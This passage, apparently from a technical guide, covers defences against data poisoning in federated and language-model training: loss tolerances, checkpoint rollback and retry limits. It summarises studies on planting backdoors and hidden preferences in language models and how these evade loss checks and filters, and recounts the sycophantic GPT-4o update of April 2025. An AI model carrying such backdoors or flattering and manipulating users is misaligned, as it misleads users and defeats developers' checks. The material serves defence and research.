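To estimate how many attacks a tolerance would miss, the developers can poison copies of the model, have clients measure the loss and then delete the copies. The attacks should vary in strength. Random noise that raises the loss fivefold doesn't help the developers choose between tolerances of 1.10 and 1.50, since both would catch it. A tolerance tuned only on the simple attacks that Khan and colleagues criticise would probably look better than it is. A more informative test would use an attacker who knows γ, aims just below the limit and has some of the evaluators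 report false losses.

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) provide a good model for such tests in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, although they were not studying poisoning. They tried to detect deliberate changes to a training run, such as freezing some of a network's layers, by measuring how complex the run's recent behaviour was. They set each candidate threshold above the largest drop in this measure in runs without such a change, kept the rule that detected the most changes, and tested it on new runs.

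In the new runs, the rule detected every case of freezing in a larger network, but missed other changes that it had been chosen to detect in the small one. When the timing of the changes varied in the small network, the rule missed some and raised alarms in unchanged runs. In those same runs, a much simpler measure, the average size of recent changes in the parameters' overall magnitude, detected every change without false alarms. Developers should therefore inject attacks at different stages of training and compare any elaborate check with a simple one.

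Once the developers have measured both error rates, choosing γ is simple. Suppose their log contains 200 clean rounds and they have tested 40 poisoned copies. They expect attackers to poison 1% of rounds, and estimate that a missed attack does as much harm as 20 false rollbacks. The counts in this table are invented, and harm is measured in units of one false rollback.

| Tolerance γ | Clean rounds over the limit | Poisoned copies caught | Expected cost per round |
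|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 24 of 200 | 37 of 40 | 0.134 |
| 1.25 | 4 of 200 | 31 of 40 | 0.065 |
| 1.40 | 1 of 200 | 20 of 40 | 0.105 |

Here 1.25 is the best of the three. If a missed attack did only five times as much harm as a false rollback, 1.25 and 1.40 would be about equally good, with harm of 0.031 and 0.030. M is usually the least certain number in the calculation, so several values are worth trying.

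The developers should then check the tolerance on rounds they did not use to choose it. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* reports such a check for individual updates. The target was to quarantine at most 3.0% of normal updates, and the measured rate on test data was 2.6%.

That rate applies only while conditions stay similar. The same paper warns that a real change in the data, such as a heatwave that alters vehicles' temperature and voltage readings, can also delay honest contributions. The server should keep logging the ratios after it starts acting on them. The developers should repeat the calibration when the loss has fallen substantially, or when the number of evaluators or the mix of clients changes.

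## Restoring the checkpoint and resuming training

### What to save besides the model

The model's parameters are enough to run it, but resuming training usually requires other saved values too. Many training algorithms adjust each parameter using a running average of recent updates rather than the latest update alone. A poisoned round distorts that average as well as the model.

Suppose the running average weights its old value by 0.9 and the new update by 0.1. Honest rounds have been producing updates of 0.10, so the average is 0.10. A poisoned round then produces an update of −1.00, which lowers the average to −0.01. If the server restores the old parameters but keeps the new average, the next honest round moves the parameter by 0.001 instead of 0.10. After seven honest rounds, the steps are still less than half the proper size.

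FPP is not exposed to this because its server only averages the clients' models, but large language models are, because their usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter. *SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists everything such a checkpoint needs. Its system adjusts a language model's learning rate during training. A bad adjustment can ruin the run, so the system restores a checkpoint whenever the training loss exceeds 1.5 times its moving average.

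| Saved item | Why resuming needs it |
|---|---|
| Model parameters | They are the model itself |
| Optimizer state | It holds the running averages that shape the next step |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | The step size depends on how far training has progressed |
| Mixed-precision state | Low-precision arithmetic uses scaling factors that change during training |
| Random-number state of every processor | It determines any random choices in the coming steps |
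| Position in the data | Without it, training would repeat or skip examples |

To test the list, the researchers raised the learning rate to eight times its normal value, restored a checkpoint, and compared the resumed run with a reference run. The two runs agreed to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ and used identical training examples. This test is worth copying because a missing item may make the model slightly worse without causing an error message.

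The system saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and keeps the latest two. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this added 0.59% to training time, or roughly 20 minutes in a 57-hour run. None of the main runs needed a rollback, so the evidence that recovery works comes from smaller runs that the researchers had made less stable. In one, they let the system multiply the learning rate by up to about 6 instead of 3.7. The loss spiked, the system restored a checkpoint, and the run finished without another severe spike.

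All parts of a checkpoint also have to come from the same step. Borrill (2026), in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, points out that AdamW's formulas make no sense if the parameters come from one step and the running averages from another. A large model's checkpoint consists of thousands of pieces that many machines write separately. If each of 4,000 pieces has a 99.99% chance of reaching storage, all of them arrive only 67% of the time. This is a rough estimate because it assumes the failures are independent. A practical solution is to mark a checkpoint as complete only after every piece has arrived, and to restore only marked checkpoints.

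Training can also restart from the parameters alone. *K2-Horizon* did this deliberately when it changed the data halfway through training its largest model, discarding the optimizer state and raising the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. This is reasonable once or twice in a run, but too slow to repeat after every bad round.

### What not to restore

A complete restoration can also bring back the cause of the failure. If the server restores the random-number state it uses to select clients, it can draw the same group again, including the attacker.

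For a similar reason, Shang and colleagues do not roll back the part of their system that sets the learning rate. It receives a large penalty when the loss spikes, and it keeps what it learned from that penalty after the model is rolled back, so it is less likely to make the same bad adjustment again.

In federated learning, the server should likewise keep its record of who trained in each discarded round, along with any reputation scores. It should also keep its count of failed attempts, because a count that reset with each rollback would never reach a limit.

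### Keeping unverified checkpoints apart

Because FPP replaces its approved checkpoint after a single check, one missed attack is enough to overwrite a good checkpoint.

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) addresses the same problem for faulty hardware. A defective processor can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, and by the time anyone notices, recent checkpoints may be corrupted. A checksum doesn't catch this, because it only shows that the file matches what the machine saved. Wang's system makes several processors repeat the same calculation and flags any whose results differ from the majority.

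In some models, a single check covers only part of the possible calculations, so the system needs a cycle of different checks and keeps three checkpoints. The latest is the newest complete copy, the candidate is awaiting further checks, and the verified one has passed them. A candidate becomes verified only after two clean cycles in a row, one before the system saves it and one after.

The second cycle is necessary because damage can occur partway through the first. Suppose each cycle runs check A and then check B, and a fault that only A can detect appears just after A has run. B passes, and the system saves a damaged candidate. When A runs again in the next cycle, it can detect the fault before the system marks the candidate as verified.

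The type of failure determines which copy the system restores. If a processor has produced wrong numbers, or if a machine has dropped out and nobody can inspect its part of the latest copy, the system restores the verified checkpoint. A processor's slowness alone is no reason to distrust the latest copy. After most other failures, the system runs the full set of checks and restores the latest copy only if they all pass.

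In one test, the system saved a candidate checkpoint at step 2 and verified it after a clean check at step 4. Wang then introduced a calculation error at step 5, and the system correctly went back to step 2. The experiments used at most 16 processors, and Wang did not measure how much the checks slow down training. The checks would not detect poisoning, because healthy processors all compute the same result from poisoned data.

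Separating the checkpoints could still help a loss check catch more attacks. In the earlier example with nine evaluators and a tolerance of 1.25, the server missed 29% of attacks that raised the loss by 40%. It would miss about 8% if it kept each new model as a candidate until a second, independent check had remeasured both the model and the reference. Approval would be slower, since only 69% of clean rounds would pass both checks, but training could continue from the candidate in the meantime.

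### Replay, skip, redraw or go further back

After restoring a checkpoint, the server can repeat the failed round exactly. That makes sense after a machine crash, which had nothing to do with the training data, but not if one of the clients is an attacker, since that client can send the same poisoned update again. When a developer holds all the data centrally, a single exact replay can still help identify the cause. If the failure doesn't recur, a hardware fault or chance is a more likely explanation than bad data.

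The server can instead skip the data it was using when the loss rose. This works best when the poisoned examples are close together and the developer knows where they are. If an attacker has scattered them through the dataset, skipping one batch leaves the rest of the poisoned examples in place. Skipping can also fail when the data did not cause the rise in loss. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, skipping suspicious batches only delayed the instability.

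FPP draws a new group of clients, which is the natural choice when each client's data stays on its own device. Rolling back further helps when the restored checkpoint is itself damaged, but it discards more good training. It is often unclear which of these situations applies, as it was for the engineers in the next case.

### A checkpoint that failed more than forty times

Loss spikes are an old problem in large language models. Shang and colleagues cite Google's PaLM as an earlier example. *K2-Horizon* gives a much more recent and detailed account of them in a 375-billion-parameter model. The engineers were dealing with instability rather than poisoning, but they faced the same decisions after each rollback.

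The model trained for 450,000 steps in two phases, with a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the latest 35 minutes of training loss for ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, including at least one loss above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted training from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps.

The monitor used only training loss, which is a poor guide to poisoning, and its fixed thresholds suited only one stage of training. Near the end of the first phase, the loss averaged 0.88, so ten steps above 0.97 were a clear warning. In the second phase, which used different data, the average was 1.01 at step 50,000 and 0.98 at the end. With the same thresholds, most steps would have met the first condition, and a brief spike above 1.2 could have caused a restart.

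Most restarts went back to the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases, 29 of them in the first phase, the team went back further, by as much as 4,217 steps. A loss spike preceded 35 of the 40.

Many spikes never affected the final model because they occurred on training branches that the team later discarded. These branches contained 69% of the spikes in the first phase and 35% in the second. The percentages make the rollbacks look more effective than they were, since a spike that recurred in five replays counts five times.

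*K2-Horizon* does not give a total for the steps lost to rollbacks. Based on the number of deeper rollbacks and the size of the deepest one in each phase, the deeper rollbacks lost between about 17,500 and 164,000 steps in total, or 4% to 36% of the length of the final run. Restarts from the latest checkpoint would add to this.

Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same point. Across ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and training passed the steps around 199,555 without a spike.

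One of the six attempts had succeeded from the same checkpoint, so the replays cannot have been identical. Large training runs often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which causes tiny differences in the result. Those differences have much longer to grow over 3,500 steps than over 38, which may be why the deeper rollback worked.

However, more spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past the last of these spikes only after the team went back to step 200,000.

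Going back that far discarded about 520 steps. Each retry that reached the spike repeated about 20 steps, so 26 retries took as much training as the deeper rollback, not counting the time to relaunch the job. It was reasonable to try the first few retries, but not the last dozen or so.

The team deliberately left the monitor without a limit on retries. Repeated failures at one checkpoint draw the attention of an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. Meanwhile, a retry might get past the failure. But an alert after the third failure would have drawn the engineer's attention much sooner.

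The monitor for the team's previous model worked in almost the same way. *K2-V2* gives its rule for choosing a checkpoint:

restart step = ⌊spike step / I⌋ × I

Here I is the number of steps between checkpoints, and the brackets mean rounding down. With checkpoints every 250 steps, a spike at step 199,555 sends training back to step 199,500. A spike at step 199,501 would send it back to the same checkpoint, which the system had saved one step before the loss crossed the threshold. The rule guarantees a complete checkpoint, but the model in it may be unhealthy.

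Such trouble is much more frequent in some models than in others. Four of the five smaller models in *K2-Horizon* needed at most 1.2 deeper rollbacks per 100,000 steps, compared with 13.8 for the largest model in its first phase. The fifth, with 7 billion parameters, was once rolled back 22,124 steps, which would have been impossible if the system had kept only its last two checkpoints.

### How attackers can stall training

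Redrawing clients works well only if the server has a good chance of drawing a group without attackers. Suppose a of the N clients are attackers, the server draws k clients at random, and every attacker ruins every round it joins. The chance of a clean round is:

P(clean) = C(N − a, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from N. On average, the server needs 1 / P(clean) draws to get one clean round.

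With twelve clients and six per round, there are 924 possible groups. If one client is an attacker, 462 of these groups exclude it, so a clean round takes two draws on average. If three are attackers, only 84 groups exclude them all, and the average rises to 11 draws. The table also covers rounds with three clients instead of six.

| Attackers among 12 clients | Six per round: chance of a clean round | Six per round: average draws | Three per round: chance of a clean round | Three per round: average draws |
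|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 23% | 4.4 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 9% | 11 | 38% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3% | 33 | 25% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 924 | 9% | 11 |

These figures assume that the check makes no mistakes. If it also discards 17% of clean rounds, as in the earlier example with nine evaluators, the average number of draws with six clients per round rises from 2 to 2.4 with one attacker and from 11 to 13 with three. The server may also need many more draws than average. With three attackers and a perfect check, it needs 32 draws for a 95% chance of at least one clean round.

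Reputation scores help only gradually, because with three attackers the server would also discard 88% of the rounds an honest client takes part in. With FPP's penalties, an attacker's reputation would take about 33 rounds to fall to half of an honest client's.

Smaller groups are a more immediate remedy. With three attackers, drawing three clients at a time instead of six makes a clean round about four times as likely. But an average of three updates is noisier, and secure aggregation then hides each client's update among only three.

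If there is only one attacker and it caused the failure, the six clients that did not take part must all be honest, so the server can do even better by training with them next. This hardly helps with three attackers, because the other six are honest only if all three attackers were in the failed group. The chance of that is 10%, compared with 9% for a random draw. Repeatedly using the same six clients would also leave out everyone else's data.

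In larger systems, the expected number of attackers per round matters more than the number in the whole population. In Assumpção and Villas's simulation, with 345 clients, three attackers and seven clients per round, a random round would have no attackers 94% of the time. But if 10% of a very large population were attackers and the server drew 100 clients per round, it would need about 38,000 draws on average to get a round without attackers. If each attacker could ruin a round, rollback would then be useless unless the server could also remove attackers or limit their influence some other way.

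### When to stop retrying

Developers can base a limit on retries on how often they expect attempts to fail. Suppose they expect one attacker among twelve clients, six of which train in each round, and a false rollback rate of 17%. An attempt then fails about 59% of the time, and five attempts in a row fail about 7% of the time. After five failures, they should doubt their assumptions. There may be more attackers than they thought, the check may be faulty, or the checkpoint may contain damage.

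Going further back automatically at that point would be a mistake. With three attackers and a perfect check, five attempts in a row fail 62% of the time, even when the checkpoint is sound. If the server went back one more round after every five failures, it would lose rounds more often than it gained them, and attackers could erase the model's progress without getting a poisoned round approved.

The server should therefore find out more before it goes back. A possible sequence, which nobody seems to have tested as a whole, is:

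1. **Retry up to five times with new clients.** Keep the failure count and the list of participants after each rollback. For instability in a single organisation's training run, where each retry repeats nearly the same calculation, three attempts are probably enough.
2. **Measure the restored model again.** Use a fresh group of evaluators, and have the same group measure an older checkpoint. If the restored model's recorded loss was too low by chance, correct it. If the model is still better than the older one, stay with it and try smaller groups of clients.
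3. **Go further back if the restored model looks damaged.** Go back one checkpoint, then two, four and eight, with a few attempts at each. Keep the newer checkpoints in case the diagnosis is wrong.
4. **Pause and ask a person.** Do this when smaller groups also fail, when the deeper rollbacks reach a set limit, or when the measurements disagree.

The second step is less useful for instability. In the 375-billion-parameter model, the loss was normal right after each restart, yet returning to an earlier checkpoint helped. A developer with a similar problem could skip that step and return to an earlier checkpoint after the third failure. Lowering the learning rate is another option, as in the MATLAB rule with the 4% tolerance, but it doesn't address the cause if an attacker is responsible.

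Deeper rollbacks are possible only if the older checkpoints still exist. For a small federated model, the server can keep them all. The network in FPP's main experiments takes up roughly half a megabyte, so 300 checkpoints would need about 160 megabytes. But the final parameters of the 375-billion-parameter model take up 758 gigabytes without optimizer state, and the team deleted most of its older checkpoints, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. If a poisoning is discovered much later, the approved checkpoints may all contain it, so deciding how far back to go is then a separate problem.

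A limit on failed attempts at each checkpoint is not enough. In the failure described above, the point of failure moved forward several times, from about step 199,540 to 199,860, 199,900 and finally 200,520, and each new checkpoint would have restarted the count. The server also needs a limit over a longer period, such as 20 failed attempts in any 100. With one attacker among twelve clients, though, about 59 in 100 attempts would fail in normal operation, so the developers have to set this limit according to the failure rate they are willing to accept.

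The person who takes over should get the list of participants in each failed round, the losses of the discarded and restored models, and the checkpoints the server has already tried. They can then exclude clients, correct the reference loss, change the size of the groups, or end the run and keep the last approved model. Pausing a large training run leaves processors idle, so it may be worth retrying until someone responds. There is less reason to keep retrying in federated training, since every retry gives the attackers another chance to get a poisoned round past the check.

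## Poisoning that validation loss does not show

The server rolls back only if the validation loss rises. A backdoor doesn't have to raise the loss, because ordinary validation data rarely includes the inputs that trigger it.

### Ten thousand photographs without a trigger

Suppose the server tests each new model on 10,000 ordinary photographs, and the last approved model had a loss of 0.60. An attacker plants a backdoor that makes the new model label any car with a small yellow sticker as a bird. None of the test photographs shows such a sticker, so the model's answers on them hardly change and its loss is, say, 0.603. With a tolerance of 1.25, the limit is 0.75 and the server approves the model. It would approve the model even with a tolerance of 1.01, where the limit is 0.606.

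The attacker can also try to keep the loss low. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), a paper on detecting backdoors, explains that attackers train on a mixture of poisoned and correctly labelled examples so that the model learns the hidden behaviour without getting worse at its main task.

A few stickers in the validation set would make little difference. If a share s of the photographs showed the sticker, and the backdoored model had a loss of 10 on each of them, the average would pass the limit only if:

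s × (10 − 0.60) > 0.15

This requires s to be above 1.6%, or about 160 of the 10,000 photographs. Ten such photographs would raise the loss only to 0.61. Developers who knew about the sticker could test for it separately, but normally only the attacker knows the trigger.

Once the server has approved the backdoored model, later rollbacks restore it, so the safeguard can help the attacker. Honest training sometimes gradually removes a backdoor, but if the attacker spoils a later round with noise, the server discards that round's honest updates and returns to the backdoored checkpoint.

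### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tracked a backdoor as it developed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to follow instructions, using about 500 examples for each of ten tasks. They added 100 poisoned examples, which taught the model to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive.

After two passes over the data, the model misjudged 21.4% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, and after ten passes it misjudged 92.8%. Validation accuracy rose much earlier, and after two passes was only 4.5% lower than after ten. A developer comparing the two versions by accuracy would have chosen the one with the far stronger backdoor. Stopping early would have limited the damage, but a developer who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to give up the extra accuracy.

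The loss on individual training examples was more informative than the average. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two passes eliminated half of the poisoned ones. Retraining on the rest reduced the misjudged texts to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%. But after six passes the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the data.

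*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, later showed how little poisoned data an attacker needs. The researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

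An attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

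Standard tests did not reveal this kind of poisoning. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Its accuracy on eight common benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

Taking validation data from the same source as the training data wouldn't help much either. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain roughly 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned one. Even then, the poisoned model would probably have a lower loss on that document than a clean model would, because it has learned to expect gibberish after the trigger.

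These results also weaken the case for limiting each contributor to a small percentage of the data. If 250 documents are enough regardless of the dataset's size, a contributor who supplies 0.1% of a large dataset can include far more than 250 poisoned documents. However, producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The pretraining backdoors also did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although Souly and colleagues cite work on larger models in which backdoors survived it.

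In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference, such as for a particular country, using training examples that never openly mentioned it. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, which is realistic if one party supplies a whole dataset but not if thousands of people contribute to it.

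The attack survived 11 defences that inspected, filtered or rewrote the data. One defence used a separate model, given an exact description of the attack, to remove suspicious examples. Another used a model to paraphrase every answer. The researchers did not measure validation loss, but the poisoned examples were short, ordinary answers, so there is little reason to expect a loss check to do better.

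Asking the finished models directly about their preferences was more useful. A judging model found the poisoned models' answers suspicious in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations for a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated audit, in which one model interrogated another at length, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

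### BaFFLe's test of each class

A backdoor may still have side effects on ordinary data, but averaging the loss can hide them. With ten equally common classes, the loss on photographs of cars could triple from 0.60 to 1.80 while the overall loss rose only to 0.72, still below the limit of 0.75.

BaFFLe looks for such side effects. Like FPP, it tests only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation, and it discards the whole round if the model fails. But instead of reporting their losses, the clients vote. In each round, the server sends the new model and a set of recently approved ones to randomly chosen clients, called validators. Each validator runs an outlier test on its own data:

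1. For each class, it calculates two error rates: the share of its examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get this label.
2. It calculates how much each rate changed between each approved model and the next. With ten classes, every update is then described by 20 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space.
3. It does the same for the change from the last approved model to the new one.
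4. It calculates the new point's local outlier factor, which compares the point's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from theirs. A factor well above 1 means that the point is unusually isolated.
5. It votes to reject the model if this factor is higher than the average factor of the latest approved updates.

The look-back window is the number of past updates in the comparison. With a window of 20, the test uses the ten nearest neighbours and averages the factors of the last five updates to set the threshold, which therefore adapts to how much the errors normally change. But a backdoored model that passes the test joins the history, and validators then compare later models with it.

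### How many votes to require

The server rejects the model if at least q of the n validators vote against it. A few dishonest validators can cancel good rounds if q is too low, or protect a poisoned model by voting for it if q is too high. Honest validators also make mistakes. For example, a validator with few photographs of cars may not notice that the model has become worse at recognising them.

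Andreina and colleagues use one symbol for the mistakes honest validators make on clean and on poisoned models, but it is clearer to separate them. Suppose m of the validators are dishonest. Let a be the share of honest validators who wrongly reject a clean model, and b the share who correctly reject a poisoned one. The quorum works if:

m + a × (n − m) < q ≤ b × (n − m)

With ten validators, three of them dishonest, and no honest mistakes, any quorum from four to seven works. If only half of the honest validators notice a poisoned model, as in the worst case in the paper's tests with a disguised backdoor, the quorum would have to be above 3 but no more than 3.5, which is impossible for a whole number of votes. With two dishonest validators, a quorum of three or four works, so the practical limit is two, although the paper puts it at 3.33.

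Andreina and colleagues recommend a quorum of five to seven, based on experiments without dishonest votes. If two of ten validators are dishonest and four of the eight honest ones fail to notice the poisoning, only four vote against the model and it passes. The recommended quorum is therefore too high if some attackers also vote.

### What BaFFLe caught and missed

BaFFLe was tested on two image classifiers. One used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, divided among 100 clients, and the attacker made it label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The other used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients, and the attacker made it label one whole class as another. In both cases, ten clients trained in each round and ten validators voted. The clients' data differed, and no validator had examples of the backdoor.

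The main tests started with a model trained for 10,000 clean rounds. The researchers then ran 50 more, with poisoned updates in rounds 30, 35 and 40, and repeated this five times. The table gives results for a quorum of five when the server held 10% of the CIFAR-10 data or 1% of the FEMNIST data. The validators raised no false alarms on FEMNIST.

| Look-back window | CIFAR-10: clean rounds rejected by validators | CIFAR-10: clean rounds rejected by the server alone | CIFAR-10: attacks missed by validators | CIFAR-10: attacks missed by the server alone | FEMNIST: attacks missed by validators |
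|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 19.3% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 11.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 15.8% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The vote reduced false alarms. A single test on the server's data rejected between 11% and 19% of clean rounds, while the validators voting together rejected at most about 2%.

However, the results depended heavily on the window. With a window of ten, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST, whoever ran the test. With a window of 30, the validators missed most of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers chose 20 after seeing these results, which a developer who doesn't know what the attack will look like can't do. Each miss rate also comes from at most 15 attacks, and even with no misses in 15, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

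The FEMNIST attack was also fairly easy to notice, because it changed the label of a whole class and many validators would have ordinary examples of it. The CIFAR-10 attack is closer to a hidden backdoor. The researchers designed their test for backdoors like this one, whose trigger is a natural feature of the image. A small artificial mark used as a trigger might have fewer side effects.

When BaFFLe's validators and server voted together, they caught every attempt by an attacker who knew how the defense worked and tried to avoid visible errors. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the three ways of dividing the data. Adding the validators probably helped because the attacker could check the model's errors on its own data but not on theirs.

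The researchers also turned BaFFLe on early in training, at round 530, after two poisoned updates had gone through, and it caught all but one of the later attacks. The early backdoors in the CIFAR-10 model faded within a round, so they did not distort the history for long.

The main drawback is the amount of data sent. Each model took up about 10 megabytes, so a window of 20 models meant sending about 200 megabytes to every validator, or about 20 megabytes with compression. A large language model's history would be far too big to send to phones. Language models also have no short list of classes, so developers would have to group the test questions by topic or type of task.

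*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) retests BaFFLe with 20 clients, 40% of them attackers. The backdoor still worked on up to 9.7% of attempts. Test accuracy also fell because BaFFLe rejects the whole combined model, including the honest updates. The paper's competing method was over 20 times faster at run time.

### SafeSplit's rollback without a loss

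A model's parameters may also show signs of a backdoor. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) uses the parameters to decide how far to roll back when the server can't measure the loss. It is designed for split learning, in which the server holds the middle layers of a model and the clients hold the first and last ones. Clients train one after another, each starting from the model the previous client produced, so if one plants a backdoor, every later client trains a poisoned model.

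The server keeps the last N versions of its layers, where N is the number of clients, and gives each version two scores. One measures how unusual the client's changes were. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns in the changes from fine detail, and compares the broad patterns with those of the other versions. The other score is based on the angle between versions:

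θ = arccos((B₁ · B₂) / (‖B₁‖ × ‖B₂‖))

B₁ and B₂ are the parameters of two versions of the model, each written as a long list of numbers. The server tracks how quickly the angles between these lists change from one client to the next. Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to stand out on both scores because it contradicts what the model has learned from honest clients.

A version counts as benign if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores. The server goes back to the latest such version, and the next client continues from there. With ten clients, six versions qualify on each score, so at least two qualify on both, and the server always has a version to restore.

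The drawback of this guarantee is that four of the ten versions fail each test even when every client is honest. If honest versions rank in random order, the server therefore skips the latest one at least 40% of the time. This may explain why SafeSplit reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.3% to 66.6% after 50 rounds without an attack. The SafeSplit paper calls this drop insignificant, but it is a noticeable loss if attacks are rare.

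In their experiments, usually with two attackers among ten clients, SafeSplit kept the backdoor's success rate below 5% in every case. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for SafeSplit with the same numbers of clients and attackers. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Dataset | SafeSplit, original tests | No defence, retest | SafeSplit, retest | SecureSplit, retest |
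|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | at most 0.3% | 94% | 32% | 4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% | 92% | 23% | 5% |
| ImageNette (photographs) | not tested | 72% | 15% | 6% |
| CINIC-10 (small photographs) | not tested | 87% | 27% | 8% |

SecureSplit filters out suspicious intermediate results from the clients before the server trains on them, so it doesn't need a rollback. Dou and colleagues do not explain why SafeSplit did so much worse than in the original paper. They also had an interest in the outcome, as did Rieger and colleagues. Until someone else repeats the comparison, it seems safest to assume that SafeSplit weakens backdoors considerably but may not remove them.

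### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can pass its tests and still be bad, even without poisoning. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

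Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of its behaviour. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because a good earlier version was available, but the company decided to use it based on watching the model in use.

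One likely reason the user test was a poor safeguard is that OpenAI's user tests rely partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and testing it on their ratings makes the change look like an improvement. The same problem occurs if developers take both their training and validation examples from a poisoned dataset.

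OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and decided that behavioural problems can block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good.

### What to add to the approval test

The loss check is still worth running in every round, because it takes little compute and detects severe damage. The table lists checks that could supplement it.

| Extra check | When to run it | Main cost |
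|---|---|---|
| Loss for each class or type of task | every round | more test examples, and clients reveal which classes they hold |
| Votes on changes in each class's errors | before saving an approved checkpoint | about 200 megabytes per validator in BaFFLe's tests |
| Unusual changes in parameters | when the server can't measure loss | many honest rounds discarded |
| Tests for specific unwanted behaviour | before saving an approved checkpoint and before release | work to write and update the tests, and false alarms to investigate |
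| Hands-on testing by people | before release | staff time and delay |

Separate losses for each class are the easiest addition, but they need wider tolerances. With ten equal classes, each average uses a tenth of the examples, so its random error is about three times as large. Also, if each of the ten tests independently rejects 1% of clean rounds, together they reject almost 10%. For the total to be 1%, each test can reject only about 0.1% of clean rounds.

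The server doesn't have to run the more demanding checks every round. It can keep candidate checkpoints separate from approved ones, much as Wang's system does, and run these checks only before approving a candidate. With ten validators and 200 megabytes per validator each round, BaFFLe would send 600 gigabytes over 300 rounds. Running it every tenth round would reduce this to 60 gigabytes, but the developers would have to recalibrate it because honest models differ more after ten rounds than after one. A rollback could also discard up to ten rounds of training instead of one.

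At least some of the test data should come from a source that the training contributors can't influence. For a language model, this could be a set of questions that the developers wrote and never used for training. Some questions should test for behaviour the model must not have, and some should contain likely triggers, such as names, dates or odd strings of characters. Running these tests takes little effort, but they can reveal only the problems that the developers thought to test for.

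Hands-on testing can find problems that nobody anticipated, as it nearly did with GPT-4o, but it helps only if the testers can stop a release. The testing is too slow to repeat every round and is unlikely to uncover a secret trigger.

A narrow backdoor could pass all of these checks. The server should therefore record which tests each saved checkpoint passed. If the developers later learn of a new trigger, they can test the saved models for it.

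## Recovering when the poisoning is discovered late

The loss check finds severe damage almost at once, but other poisoning can take much longer to discover. A backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged may go unnoticed until a user reports a strange answer. Methods for identifying malicious clients are also slow. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain in *FedRecover* that these methods need enough updates to reach a confident decision, and by then the clients have often already poisoned the model.

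Until the poisoning is discovered, the server continues to approve and save models. Assumpcao and Villas's method keeps only the latest approved checkpoint, so rolling back after a late discovery would restore a poisoned model. To recover, the server also needs older checkpoints.

### Poisoned in round 143, discovered after round 180

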